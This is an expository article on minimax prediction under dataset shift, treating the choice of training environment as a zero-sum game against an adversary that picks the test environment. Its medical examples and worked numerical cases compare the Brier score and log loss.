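# Minimax prediction under dataset shift: choosing the training environment that minimises worst-case risk

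## What is dataset shift, and how is a predictor's worst case measured?

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train a predictor and the distribution of the cases it is later used on. The usual ways of judging a predictor, such as cross-validation or a held-out test set, assume that these distributions are the same, so they don't detect a shift. An alternative is to list the distributions that could plausibly arise in use and judge the predictor by the one on which it does worst. Minimax prediction looks for the predictor whose worst result is as good as possible.

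Medicine has many examples. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, trained models to diagnose appendicitis on 430 children from a hospital in Regensburg, then tested them on 301 children from a hospital in Düsseldorf. In Regensburg 57.2% of the children had appendicitis, in Düsseldorf 76.2%. The Düsseldorf patients were also younger, and most of the other recorded variables differed too. The AUROC of one model, a random forest, fell from 0.96 to 0.85. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly drawn sick patient above a randomly drawn healthy one.)

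This can happen even when the patients differ little. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) studied a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at two hospitals in one network. The model was less accurate at the second hospital, although demographics and disease prevalence were similar. Doctors there ordered a laboratory test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first.

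How severe such a drop appears depends on the metric. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found smaller falls in AUROC at new hospitals than earlier studies had suggested. It also cites a 2019 competition in which AUROC fell only a little at the new hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making no predictions on a measure of timely detection. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can score well even when its probabilities are far off. The theory of worst-case prediction therefore starts from a loss on the forecast itself.

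### Environments and risk

An environment is a joint distribution of inputs X and label Y: one hospital in one period, for example. Write Pₑ for the distribution in environment e, and Eₑ for an expectation under it. A predictor f turns inputs x into a forecast f(x), and a loss ℓ(y, q) gives the cost of forecasting q when the label turns out to be y. The risk of f in e is its expected loss there:

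Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[ℓ(Y, f(X))].

The environment set 𝓔 contains every environment that might arise in use. The worst-case risk of f is

sup { Rₑ(f) : e ∈ 𝓔 },

where the supremum is the smallest number that none of these risks exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some environment attains it. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses this quantity, written as a maximum, as his main measure of how well a predictor carries over to new data.

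The modeller has to choose 𝓔, and the choice can decide which predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. In one of Arjovsky's examples, the first input X₁ is noise with variance 1, the label is Y = X₁ plus further noise, and the second input is X₂ = βY plus noise, where β differs between environments. The training data come from two environments, with β = 10 and β = 20. In both, X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does, and if 𝓔 contained only those two, a modeller would be right to use it. If 𝓔 instead allows β to be any real number, every linear predictor that gives X₂ a nonzero weight has infinite worst-case squared error. A linear predictor that ignores X₂ has the same risk for every β, and the best of these is f(X) = X₁.

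Smaller sets of environments are often more realistic. Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed, those whose distribution given the fixed ones may shift, and the rest, whose conditional distribution stays fixed. They limit the size of the shift by requiring the new environment to be a subpopulation that makes up a stated fraction of the original. For the sepsis model, they fixed demographics and disease status and let test ordering vary. At a fraction of 39%, the test-ordering rate was 23%, the same as at the second hospital, and the estimated worst-case accuracy was close to the model's actual accuracy there. Such close agreement isn't guaranteed, because worst-case accuracy only has to be no higher than actual accuracy, and the result comes from a single pair of hospitals.

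### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factorises in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y). In two common kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a second hospital admits younger children, but a child of a given age with given findings is just as likely to have appendicitis as before, so the correct forecast for each child is unchanged. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) points out that the risk can still change. If half the patients of one type have the disease and a tenth of those of another type do, correct forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.25 on the first type and 0.09 on the second. The same predictor, giving every patient the correct forecast, then has a risk of 0.122 at a hospital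 where the first type makes up 20% of patients and 0.218 at one where it makes up 80%.

Label shift is a change in the label frequencies, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. The two German hospitals differed in many other ways, but their prevalences show the effect. Suppose that at both hospitals a symptom occurs in 80% of children with appendicitis and 20% of children without it. By Bayes' rule, a child with the symptom has appendicitis with probability 0.84 at the Regensburg prevalence and 0.93 at the Düsseldorf prevalence. The correct forecast therefore changes even though the symptom rates within each group do not.

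The third kind is a change in the association between the label and a cue, which is an input feature that a predictor may rely on. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a well-known case in which a model of deaths from pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because staff were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The original study was meant to help decide whom to admit, and the model would have underestimated asthmatic patients' risk if used for that purpose.

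The people who build a model may not notice a cue of this kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at an Indiana network. A neural network could identify an image's hospital system from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy for both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled data from those two. A network trained on the pooled data reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether it had learned to recognise the hospital, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed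 only in how common pneumonia was at each site. A tenfold difference in prevalence between the sites improved results on the pooled data but not on images from Indiana.

### Scoring a probability forecast

A scoring rule is a loss function for probability forecasts. Let p be the true probability that Y = 1 and q the forecast. The rule is proper if the expected loss is lowest at q = p, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, explain propriety as a way to motivate honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is p minimises her own expected loss by announcing p.

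The strictly proper rules that matter most here are the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the squared error (y − q)², which lies between 0 and 1. Log loss is −ln q when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − q) when it is 0, and it has no upper bound. The zero–one loss counts a forecast as wrong if it falls on the wrong side of one half, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same loss. It is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes.

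Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Log loss also splits into a part that depends only on p and an excess that is zero only at q = p. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast.

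The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. When the label is 0, a forecast of 0.99 gives a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. If the forecast rises to 0.9999, the Brier score barely changes, while the log loss doubles to 9.2. At a forecast of exactly 1, the log loss is infinite.

With more than two labels, the Brier score is the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. In a three-outcome example from *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (2007), a forecast of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 scores 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8 when the first outcome occurs. The maximum score is 2, for a forecast that puts all its probability on a single wrong label. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses this version, and its experiments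 on medical images gave less extreme results under shift with it than with log loss. For two labels, the sum is twice (y − q)², so its values need halving before comparison with the binary score.

### The best predictor in one environment

The Bayes predictor of an environment is the predictor with the lowest risk there. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, it is the conditional distribution of Y given X, which for a binary label means fₑ(x) = Pₑ(Y = 1 | X = x). This follows from applying the algebra above separately at each value of x. The Bayes predictor's risk in its own environment is the Bayes risk, the lowest risk that any predictor with the same inputs can achieve there.

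If inputs are absent or uninformative, the Bayes risk depends only on the probability p of the label. Under the Brier score it is p(1 − p). Under log loss it is the Shannon entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both are zero when the label is certain and highest at p = 1/2, where they equal 0.25 and about 0.69. With informative inputs, the Bayes risk is the average of the same expression over X, with p replaced by the conditional probability at each x. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call the Bayes risk generalised entropy because every loss function yields a measure of uncertainty in this way. The environment with the highest Bayes risk, called the least favourable one, becomes important when an adversary chooses the test environment.

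### Average, target or worst case

A modeller who expects shift could minimise at least three different things, and they can favour different predictors. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the only input is a binary cue. In environment A the cue matches the label 90% of the time, in environment B only 10%. One predictor trusts the cue and forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. Another ignores it and always forecasts 0.5. Their risks under the Brier score are:

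| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average, with weight 0.9 on A | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the cue | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.154 | 0.73 |
| Always forecasts 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Trusting the cue is better if A is the known target, and also better on average if A has more than three quarters of the weight, but its worst-case risk is much higher.

To minimise risk in a known target environment, the modeller needs data from that environment. Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs can be enough, because the relation between inputs and label stays the same and the modeller only has to reweight the training cases to match the new inputs. If that relation also changes, the modeller needs some knowledge of the labels or of how they have shifted. Even labelled data may not help much. When Marcinkevičs and colleagues retrained their random forest on the Regensburg data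 plus 80% of the Düsseldorf data, its AUROC was 0.87 on the remaining Düsseldorf patients, compared with 0.85 for the original model on all the Düsseldorf patients. Only about 60 patients were left for testing, so the difference could be due to chance.

Average risk requires a probability for each environment. Arjovsky accepts that averaging makes perfect sense when the modeller has these probabilities, but people often know something about which environments are likely without being able to write it down as a distribution. Even if they can, the integrals may be intractable. Pooling the training data avoids having to choose probabilities, but it weights each environment by its share of the data collected, and future cases may not come in the same proportions.

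To measure worst-case risk, the modeller needs to know which environments are possible, but not how likely each one is. This is still a strong assumption, as the example with β showed. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues for worst-case evaluation because averages hide failures. It examines 24 quantities that researchers had proposed for predicting how well a neural network will do on new data. Some did well on average, but every one of them got the direction of the effect wrong every time under at least one change to the experimental set-up.

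The drawback of worst-case risk is that one hard environment can determine it. If labels in one hospital are close to random, every predictor does poorly there, and the worst case may not distinguish a predictor that does well everywhere else from one that does not. Some researchers therefore subtract a baseline from the risk in each environment before taking the maximum. Regret, for example, uses the Bayes risk as the baseline.

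## How does choosing a training environment become a game?

The modeller picks a predictor, and circumstances then determine the environment in which people use it. If the modeller imagines an opponent who always chooses the environment where that predictor's risk is highest, minimising worst-case risk becomes a zero-sum game.

### Players, moves and payoff

The modeller chooses a predictor f, and the adversary chooses an environment e from the environment set 𝓔. The adversary then gains Rₑ(f), the risk of f in e, and the modeller loses the same amount. Both players know the environment set and the loss function. Because the risk is an expected loss, luck in individual cases does not affect the result.

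The adversary need not be a real person. Doctors who order more laboratory tests aren't trying to defeat a sepsis model. In some applications, though, people do react to a predictor, and Kühne and colleagues study games of this kind. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Buyers who work out how these affect the premium can fit more safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose another colour, which has no effect on the chance of a claim. They want a low premium and aren't trying to make the insurer's forecasts worse. Still, the insurer's risk can't exceed its worst-case risk over all the environments buyers can create. Assuming an adversary therefore gives a guarantee that holds whatever the real people want, although it can be loose if their aims are very different from the adversary's.

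In that game, as in most real deployments, the modeller moves first: the insurer publishes its prices and the buyers respond. Other writers let the players move at the same time, among them Grünwald and Dawid and Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*. The order can matter, because whoever moves second knows what the other has done. If the adversary moves second, the modeller can hold the risk down to

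minimax = inf over f of sup over e of Rₑ(f),

where the infimum is the largest number that none of the worst-case risks falls below. If the modeller moves second, the modeller sees e and answers with its Bayes predictor, so the payoff is the Bayes risk of e, written H(e). The best the adversary can then do is

maximin = sup over e of H(e).

The maximin is never larger than the minimax, because for any predictor f and any environment e, H(e) is at most Rₑ(f), which is at most the worst-case risk of f. When the two are equal, game theorists call that number the value of the game, and the order of play does not affect the result.

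### From predictors to training environments

So far the modeller has chosen a function from inputs to forecasts. The modeller can instead choose a training environment d. Suppose the modeller has unlimited data from d, uses a model flexible enough to represent any function, and minimises a strictly proper scoring rule. Training then produces the Bayes predictor of d, the only predictor with the lowest risk there, so choosing d amounts to choosing that predictor.

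Choosing a training environment d is as general as choosing a forecasting function f directly, provided that d can be any joint distribution. For any f, the modeller can construct an environment in which Y = 1 with probability f(x) at each x, which makes f the Bayes predictor there. The environment d may lie outside 𝓔, since only the adversary is restricted to 𝓔.

Different training environments can amount to the same move. Farnia and Tse (2016) point out in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* that the Bayes predictor depends only on the distribution of Y given X. Under pure covariate shift, that distribution is the same in every environment, so they all lead to the same predictor. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) sets up a game between a model and an adversary who controls only the inputs, and finds that the Bayes predictor is an equilibrium. However, training in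 d doesn't determine the forecast at inputs that never occur in d. Kühne and colleagues note that a reaction to the predictor can push inputs outside the range of the training data, where the predictor has to extrapolate.

The scoring rule also has to be strictly proper, or choosing an environment won't determine a single predictor. Grünwald and Dawid illustrate this with zero–one loss and a coin of unknown bias. If the coin is fair, every guessing strategy loses half the time, so all are optimal. But always guessing heads loses every time if the coin always lands tails, while guessing at random loses half the time whatever the bias. Only random guessing minimises the worst-case loss. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is strictly proper.

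### A worked example

Let the label Y be a fair coin flip, and let the inputs be two binary cues, S and Z. The stable cue S agrees with Y 75% of the time in every environment. The shifting cue Z agrees with Y with probability a, which the adversary may set anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Given Y, the two cues are independent. In a chest X-ray, S might be a shadow on the lung, and Z might be a mark left by a particular hospital's scanner.

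Suppose the modeller trains at a = 0.9. Before seeing any cue, the odds on Y = 1 are 1 to 1. Observing S = 1 multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and observing S = 0 divides them by 3. For Z the factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The Bayes predictor is therefore:

| S | Z | Odds on Y = 1 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/27 | 0.036 |

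When the cues disagree, the forecast follows Z, because in this environment Z is the better cue.

The example is symmetric between the two labels, so the risk is the same for each, and it's enough to work it out for Y = 1. If the test environment has agreement probability a, the possible cases are:

| Cues that agree with Y | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75a | (1/28)² = 0.001 |
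| S only | 0.75(1 − a) | 0.75² = 0.5625 |
| Z only | 0.25a | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Neither | 0.25(1 − a) | (27/28)² = 0.930 |

The risk is the sum of each probability times its error. At a = 0.9 this is 0.001 + 0.042 + 0.014 + 0.023 = 0.080. At a = 0.1 it is 0.000 + 0.380 + 0.002 + 0.209 = 0.591. Ignoring both cues and always forecasting 0.5 would give a risk of 0.25, so relying on Z in the wrong environment more than doubles the risk.

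Now suppose the modeller trains at a = 0.5. There Z carries no information, so its factor is 1 and the forecast depends only on S: 0.75 when S = 1 and 0.25 when S = 0. The forecast is off by 0.25 when S agrees with Y and by 0.75 when it doesn't, which gives a risk of

0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875.

The probability a doesn't appear, so the risk is 0.1875 in every environment. This is training in a randomised environment, one where the shifting cue is independent of the label. The same arithmetic gives the risk for other pairs of training and test environments:

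| Trained at | Tested at a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.591 | 0.335 | 0.272 | 0.080 |
| a = 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Of these, training at a = 0.5 has the lowest worst-case risk. To rule out every other predictor as well, consider what the adversary could achieve by moving first. The Bayes risk at agreement probability a simplifies to

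H(a) = 3u / (3 + 4u), where u = a(1 − a).

H increases with u, and u is largest at a = 0.5, where H = 0.1875. The adversary can therefore guarantee a risk of at least 0.1875, even if the modeller sees the adversary's choice and responds with the best predictor. The modeller can also keep the risk from exceeding 0.1875, so this is the value of the game, and no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. If the shift never comes, this protection leaves the modeller with a higher risk than necessary. At a = 0.9 the modeller's risk is 0.1875, while a predictor trained there would have a risk of 0.080.

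### Saddle points

A saddle point is a predictor f* and an environment e* such that neither player gains by moving alone. Write R*(f) for the risk of f in e*. The definition then requires that

R*(f*) ≤ R*(f) for every predictor f, and

Rₑ(f*) ≤ R*(f*) for every environment e in 𝓔.

In the worked example, the pair is the environment a = 0.5 and the predictor that uses only S. The modeller can't lower the risk by switching predictors while a stays at 0.5, and the adversary can't change the risk by varying a while the predictor stays the same.

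At any saddle point, the predictor is the Bayes predictor of the environment with the highest Bayes risk. The proof, which Grünwald and Dawid give in a more general form, takes a few lines:

1. No predictor has lower risk than f* in e*, so f* is a Bayes predictor of e*, and R*(f*) = H(e*).
2. For every environment e in 𝓔, H(e) ≤ Rₑ(f*) ≤ R*(f*) = H(e*). So e* has the highest Bayes risk.
3. Every predictor f has a worst-case risk of at least R*(f), which is at least R*(f*), the worst-case risk of f*. So f* is minimax-optimal.

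So e* is the least favourable environment, which may differ from the one where the modeller's current predictor does worst. A predictor trained at a = 0.9 does worst at a = 0.1, but one trained at a = 0.1 would do worst at a = 0.9. The environment to train for is a = 0.5, where the inputs are least informative about the label.

Sometimes practitioners already train in the least favourable environment. Blanchet and colleagues consider an adversary who multiplies each input by random noise, and a modeller who fits a generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Under mild conditions, the least favourable noise deletes each input independently with a fixed probability and scales up the inputs that remain. This is dropout, a common training technique that machine-learning researchers had usually explained as a way of averaging over many models.

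### Constant risk as a certificate

Finding the environment with the highest Bayes risk can be hard, but checking a proposed answer is sometimes easy. Suppose a predictor f* has the same risk c in every environment in 𝓔, and is also the Bayes predictor of some environment e* in 𝓔. Any other predictor has a risk of at least c in e*, so its worst-case risk is at least c. The worst-case risk of f* is c, so f* is minimax-optimal. Grünwald and Dawid call a predictor with constant risk an equaliser rule. The S-only predictor meets both conditions, which is enough to solve the worked example without the formula for H(a).

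*Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) also uses constant risk to show that a slightly randomised version of the rule "minimise errors on the training sample" has the lowest worst-case risk of any learning algorithm in the paper's setting.

Constant risk alone doesn't make a predictor minimax-optimal. In the worked example, always forecasting 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 in every environment, but it isn't the Bayes predictor for any of them, because S is informative in all of them. A minimax-optimal predictor also doesn't need constant risk, as changing the set of environments shows.

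Suppose the adversary can choose a only from 0.6 to 0.9, so the shifting cue Z varies in strength but is never useless or misleading. The Bayes risk is highest at a = 0.6, the point nearest 0.5, where it equals 0.182. A predictor trained there has a risk that falls steadily from 0.182 at a = 0.6 to 0.147 at a = 0.9. Neither the adversary nor the modeller can gain by moving away from 0.6, so this is a saddle point. The S-only predictor still has a constant risk of 0.1875, but this no longer shows that it is minimax, because a = 0.5 is outside the set. It ignores Z, which is informative in every environment the adversary can now choose.

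The difference of 0.006 is small, and it depends on the lower limit of 0.6 being correct. When a is below about 0.55, the S-only predictor has the lower risk, and at a = 0.1 the predictor trained at 0.6 has a risk of 0.239. A modeller who isn't sure of the limit might reasonably choose the S-only predictor and accept the extra 0.006 of risk.

### Why mixtures are needed

In both versions of the example, the adversary could choose any a within a range. Real data more often come from a few separate environments. Suppose the adversary must choose between two hospitals, one with a = 0.1 and the other with a = 0.9. Each has a Bayes risk of 0.080, so the risk is only 0.080 if the adversary moves first. If the modeller moves first and trains at either hospital alone, the adversary can raise the risk to 0.591 by choosing the other. There is no saddle point among these choices, and training in the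 environment with the highest Bayes risk (a tie, here) doesn't produce a good predictor.

The gap closes once the modeller considers mixtures of environments. In an equal-weight mixture, a fair coin toss determines which hospital each patient is drawn from. Z then agrees with Y half the time, so the mixture is the environment a = 0.5. Its Bayes predictor has a risk of 0.1875 at both hospitals, so the mixture's Bayes risk is also 0.1875, more than twice that of either hospital. Grünwald and Dawid show that a mixture's Bayes risk is always at least the weighted average of its components' Bayes risks, because a single predictor has to serve all the components.

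Letting the adversary choose mixtures of environments doesn't change the worst-case risk of any predictor. A fixed predictor's risk in a mixture is the weighted average of its risks in the components, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) relies on the same linearity when it lets an adversary randomise over ways of reweighting the training data. The highest Bayes risk, however, rises from 0.080 to 0.1875, so the maximin now equals the minimax. In the theory, the adversary already has these mixtures if the environment set is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 is convex because mixing any two of its environments gives another environment in the range.

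Training on a mixture differs from training at each hospital and combining the results. *MixMin* (2025) gives the formula for the Bayes predictor of a mixture under log loss and squared error. At each input x it is a weighted average of the separate Bayes predictors, in which each environment's weight is its share of the mixture multiplied by how common x is there. At S = 1 and Z = 1, the a = 0.9 predictor forecasts 0.964 and the a = 0.1 predictor forecasts 0.25. This input makes up 35% of cases at the first hospital and 15% at the second, so the mixture's forecast is

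(0.35 × 0.964 + 0.15 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.75.

A plain average of the two forecasts would be 0.607, which gives too little weight to S. For the two hospitals, the options compare as follows:

| What the modeller does | Risk at a = 0.1 | Risk at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains at a = 0.9 only | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Trains at each and tosses a coin to pick a predictor | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Trains at each and averages the forecasts | 0.208 | 0.208 |
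| Trains on the equal mixture | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Equal weights minimise the worst-case risk here only because the hospitals are symmetric. If three quarters of the pooled cases came from the a = 0.9 hospital, the modeller would in effect be training at a = 0.7, and the worst-case risk would be 0.311. With more environments, the modeller has to solve an optimisation problem to find the weights.

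The weights are mathematically a Bayesian prior over environments, but they mean something different. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) describes the usual Bayesian calculation as resting on the strong assumption that a true distribution generates the unknown quantity and the learner knows that distribution. The modeller in the game doesn't assume this. The weights are the ones that maximise the best predictor's risk, and they would be the same even if the second hospital saw one patient a year.

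### From Wald to maximum conditional entropy

Abraham Wald developed this approach in the 1940s and set it out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a statistical problem as a zero-sum game in which the statistician chooses a decision rule and nature chooses the distribution of the data. John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that the maximin equals the minimax in finite zero-sum games if the players may randomise. Wald extended the argument to statistics, where the least favourable prior corresponds to the least favourable mixture here.

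In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution, such as its mean, should adopt the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that fit the facts. People disagreed about why, and in 1979 the mathematician Flemming Topsøe gave a reason based on a game. One player picks a code for messages, nature picks a distribution of messages that fits the known facts, and the payoff is the average length of the coded message. Code length is log loss in another form, and the player's best strategy is to build the code for the maximum-entropy distribution.

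A small example shows why this works. Suppose a quantity can be 0, 1 or 2, and we know only that its mean is 4/7. The maximum-entropy distribution gives these values probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each probability is half the one before, so if we use this distribution as the forecast, the log loss is 0.560 for the value 0 and rises by ln 2 = 0.693 with each step. The expected log loss is therefore 0.560 + 0.693 × (4/7) = 0.956 under every distribution with that mean. Because the forecast has constant risk and is the Bayes forecast for one of the permitted distributions, it minimises worst-case log loss. Grünwald and Dawid present the general version of this argument and credit it to Topsøe, adding that it had attracted little attention.

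Their own contribution was to replace log loss with any loss function, using the Bayes risk as the entropy. They prove that, for a convex set of distributions and under a range of conditions, the action that is best for the maximum-entropy distribution also minimises worst-case expected loss. They explicitly decline to recommend either maximum entropy or minimax, and describe their aim as mathematical unification.

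Those results concern a forecast of a single unknown quantity. Farnia and Tse extended them to supervised learning, in which the predictor sees inputs X before forecasting Y. The relevant entropy is then the conditional entropy of Y given X, which is the Bayes risk when the predictor sees X. Their principle of maximum conditional entropy is to find the joint distribution in the set with the highest conditional entropy, then predict with its Bayes predictor. This is the same as finding the least favourable environment and training there.

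The adversary in Farnia and Tse's work represents ignorance due to limited data, not a change of hospital or population. Their example is predicting a trait from three million genetic markers, where no realistic sample could pin down the joint distribution. The modeller keeps the distribution of X found in the sample, keeps a few averages that link X to Y, and lets the adversary vary everything else. With squared error, and with the averages of Y² and of Y times each input held fixed, the minimax-optimal predictor is ordinary least-squares regression. This follows from the constant-risk argument, because a linear predictor's expected squared error depends only on the fixed quantities and is therefore the same for every distribution the adversary can choose. One of those distributions has a truly linear relationship, and the least-squares line is its Bayes predictor. With log loss, the same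 approach gives logistic regression. With zero–one loss, it gives a new classifier, which they call the maximum entropy machine and whose predictions are partly random, as in the coin example.

Finding the distribution with the highest conditional entropy is hard in general, because the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Farnia and Tse chose their constraints partly to get around this. Later work applies the same two steps in other settings. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) takes the test inputs as known and lets the adversary choose only how labels depend on them, subject to matching averages from the training sample. This discourages confident forecasts in regions where the training data provide little information. In *Minimax Learning for Remote Prediction*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) also account for the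 communication needed to send a compressed description of the inputs to a distant computer, and show that an approximate version of the principle still holds. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) shows that if the true distribution lies in the set, the maximum entropy is an upper limit on the risk of the minimax predictor. In the worked example, a modeller who trains at a = 0.5 therefore knows before deployment that the risk won't exceed 0.1875, as long as the assumptions about S and the range of a are correct.

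The least favourable environment can also depend on the scoring rule. In the worked example, the Brier score and log loss both lead to a = 0.5, because Z is useless for prediction at that value under any loss. But van Ommen (2019), in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, found that in a diagnosis problem where the available information left several target distributions possible, the worst-case distribution differed between the two scores, leading to different recommendations for the decision-maker.

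## What does a bounded loss such as the Brier score change?

The binary Brier score can't exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. The difference matters more for worst-case risk than for average risk, because the adversary looks for environments where the predictor is confidently wrong.

### The worked example under log loss

In the worked example, a is the probability that the shifting cue Z agrees with the label. The predictor trained at a = 0.9 gives the label that occurs a probability of 27/28 when both cues agree with it, 0.25 when only the stable cue S does, 0.75 when only Z does and 1/28 when neither does. The log losses are therefore 0.036, 1.386, 0.288 and 3.332. At a = 0.1 these four cases have probabilities 0.075, 0.675, 0.025 and 0.225, so the risk is

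0.075 × 0.036 + 0.675 × 1.386 + 0.025 × 0.288 + 0.225 × 3.332 = 1.70.

Training at a = 0.5 gives a log-loss risk of 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.56 nats in every environment. Relying on Z therefore triples the worst-case risk under log loss, and roughly triples it under the Brier score, from 0.1875 to 0.591. So the Brier score's upper bound makes little difference as long as a stays between 0.1 and 0.9.

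Now let the adversary choose any a from 0 to 1. Every predictor that trusts Z does worst at a = 0, where Z is always wrong:

| Trained at | Worst-case Brier risk | Worst-case log loss |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.654 | 1.87 |
| a = 0.99 | 0.955 | 4.07 |
| a = 0.999 | 0.995 | 6.36 |
| a = 1 | 1 | infinite |

In the last row, Z always matched the label in training, so the predictor forecasts exactly 0 or 1. Its Brier risk is 1 − a, which is 1 if the cue always fails but only 0.01 if the cue fails once in a hundred cases. Its log loss is infinite in both environments. A modeller can keep the log loss finite by limiting how close forecasts come to 0 and 1, but the worst-case loss then depends on the limit. It is 6.9 if forecasts must lie between 0.001 and 0.999, and 13.8 if they may come within a millionth of 0 or 1.

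An upper limit on the loss also makes risk easier to estimate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that raises an alarm when a model's risk has grown, assuming only that the loss is bounded. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average over 1,000 independent cases is within 0.043 of the true risk with at least 95% probability, whatever the distribution. Log loss allows no such guarantee without further assumptions. Suppose that in one case out of 100,000, a predictor assigns probability 0 to the label that occurs. Its risk is infinite, but a sample of 1,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no such case.

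### Label shift: a different training prevalence for each score

Both scores select a = 0.5 in the worked example, but their Bayes risks are different functions and can peak in different environments.

Label shift gives a simple case. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of sick people and negative for 80% of healthy people, at every hospital. The prevalence of the disease can be anything from 0 to 100%. If the modeller trains at prevalence π, Bayes' rule gives the forecasts after a positive and a negative test:

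q₊ = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)),

q₋ = 0.1π / (0.1π + 0.8(1 − π)).

The Brier risk for sick people is 0.9(1 − q₊)² + 0.1(1 − q₋)², and for healthy people it is 0.2q₊² + 0.8q₋². The risk at a hospital is the average of the two, weighted by its prevalence, so the worst case is whichever is larger. If they are equal, the predictor has the same risk at every prevalence. It is also the Bayes predictor at prevalence π, so by the constant-risk argument it is minimax-optimal. Solving numerically gives π = 0.438 under the Brier score and π = 0.483 under log loss:

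| Training prevalence | q₊ | q₋ | Brier risk, sick | Brier risk, healthy | Log loss, sick | Log loss, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.687 | 0.007 | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| 43.8% | 0.778 | 0.089 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.468 | 0.376 |
| 48.3% | 0.808 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.139 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| 50% | 0.818 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.144 | 0.400 | 0.435 |

The two answers differ mainly because of sick people who test negative. At a training prevalence of 43.8%, their forecast probability of disease is 0.089. This gives a Brier score of 0.83, close to the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 2.42. The best training prevalence is therefore slightly higher under log loss, because a higher prevalence raises the forecast after a negative test.

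Choosing the training prevalence for the wrong score raises the worst-case risk only modestly here. Training at 48.3%, the best choice for log loss, raises the worst-case Brier risk from 0.127 to 0.139. Training at 43.8%, the best choice for the Brier score, raises the worst-case log loss from 0.418 to 0.468. Giving the two labels equal weight, a common way to handle unequal classes, is close to the best choice under both scores. Training at a prevalence of 5% is far worse. If everyone at the new hospital is sick, the Brier risk is 0.69, while a forecast of 0.5 for everyone would give 0.25.

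### A shift in how doctors prescribe

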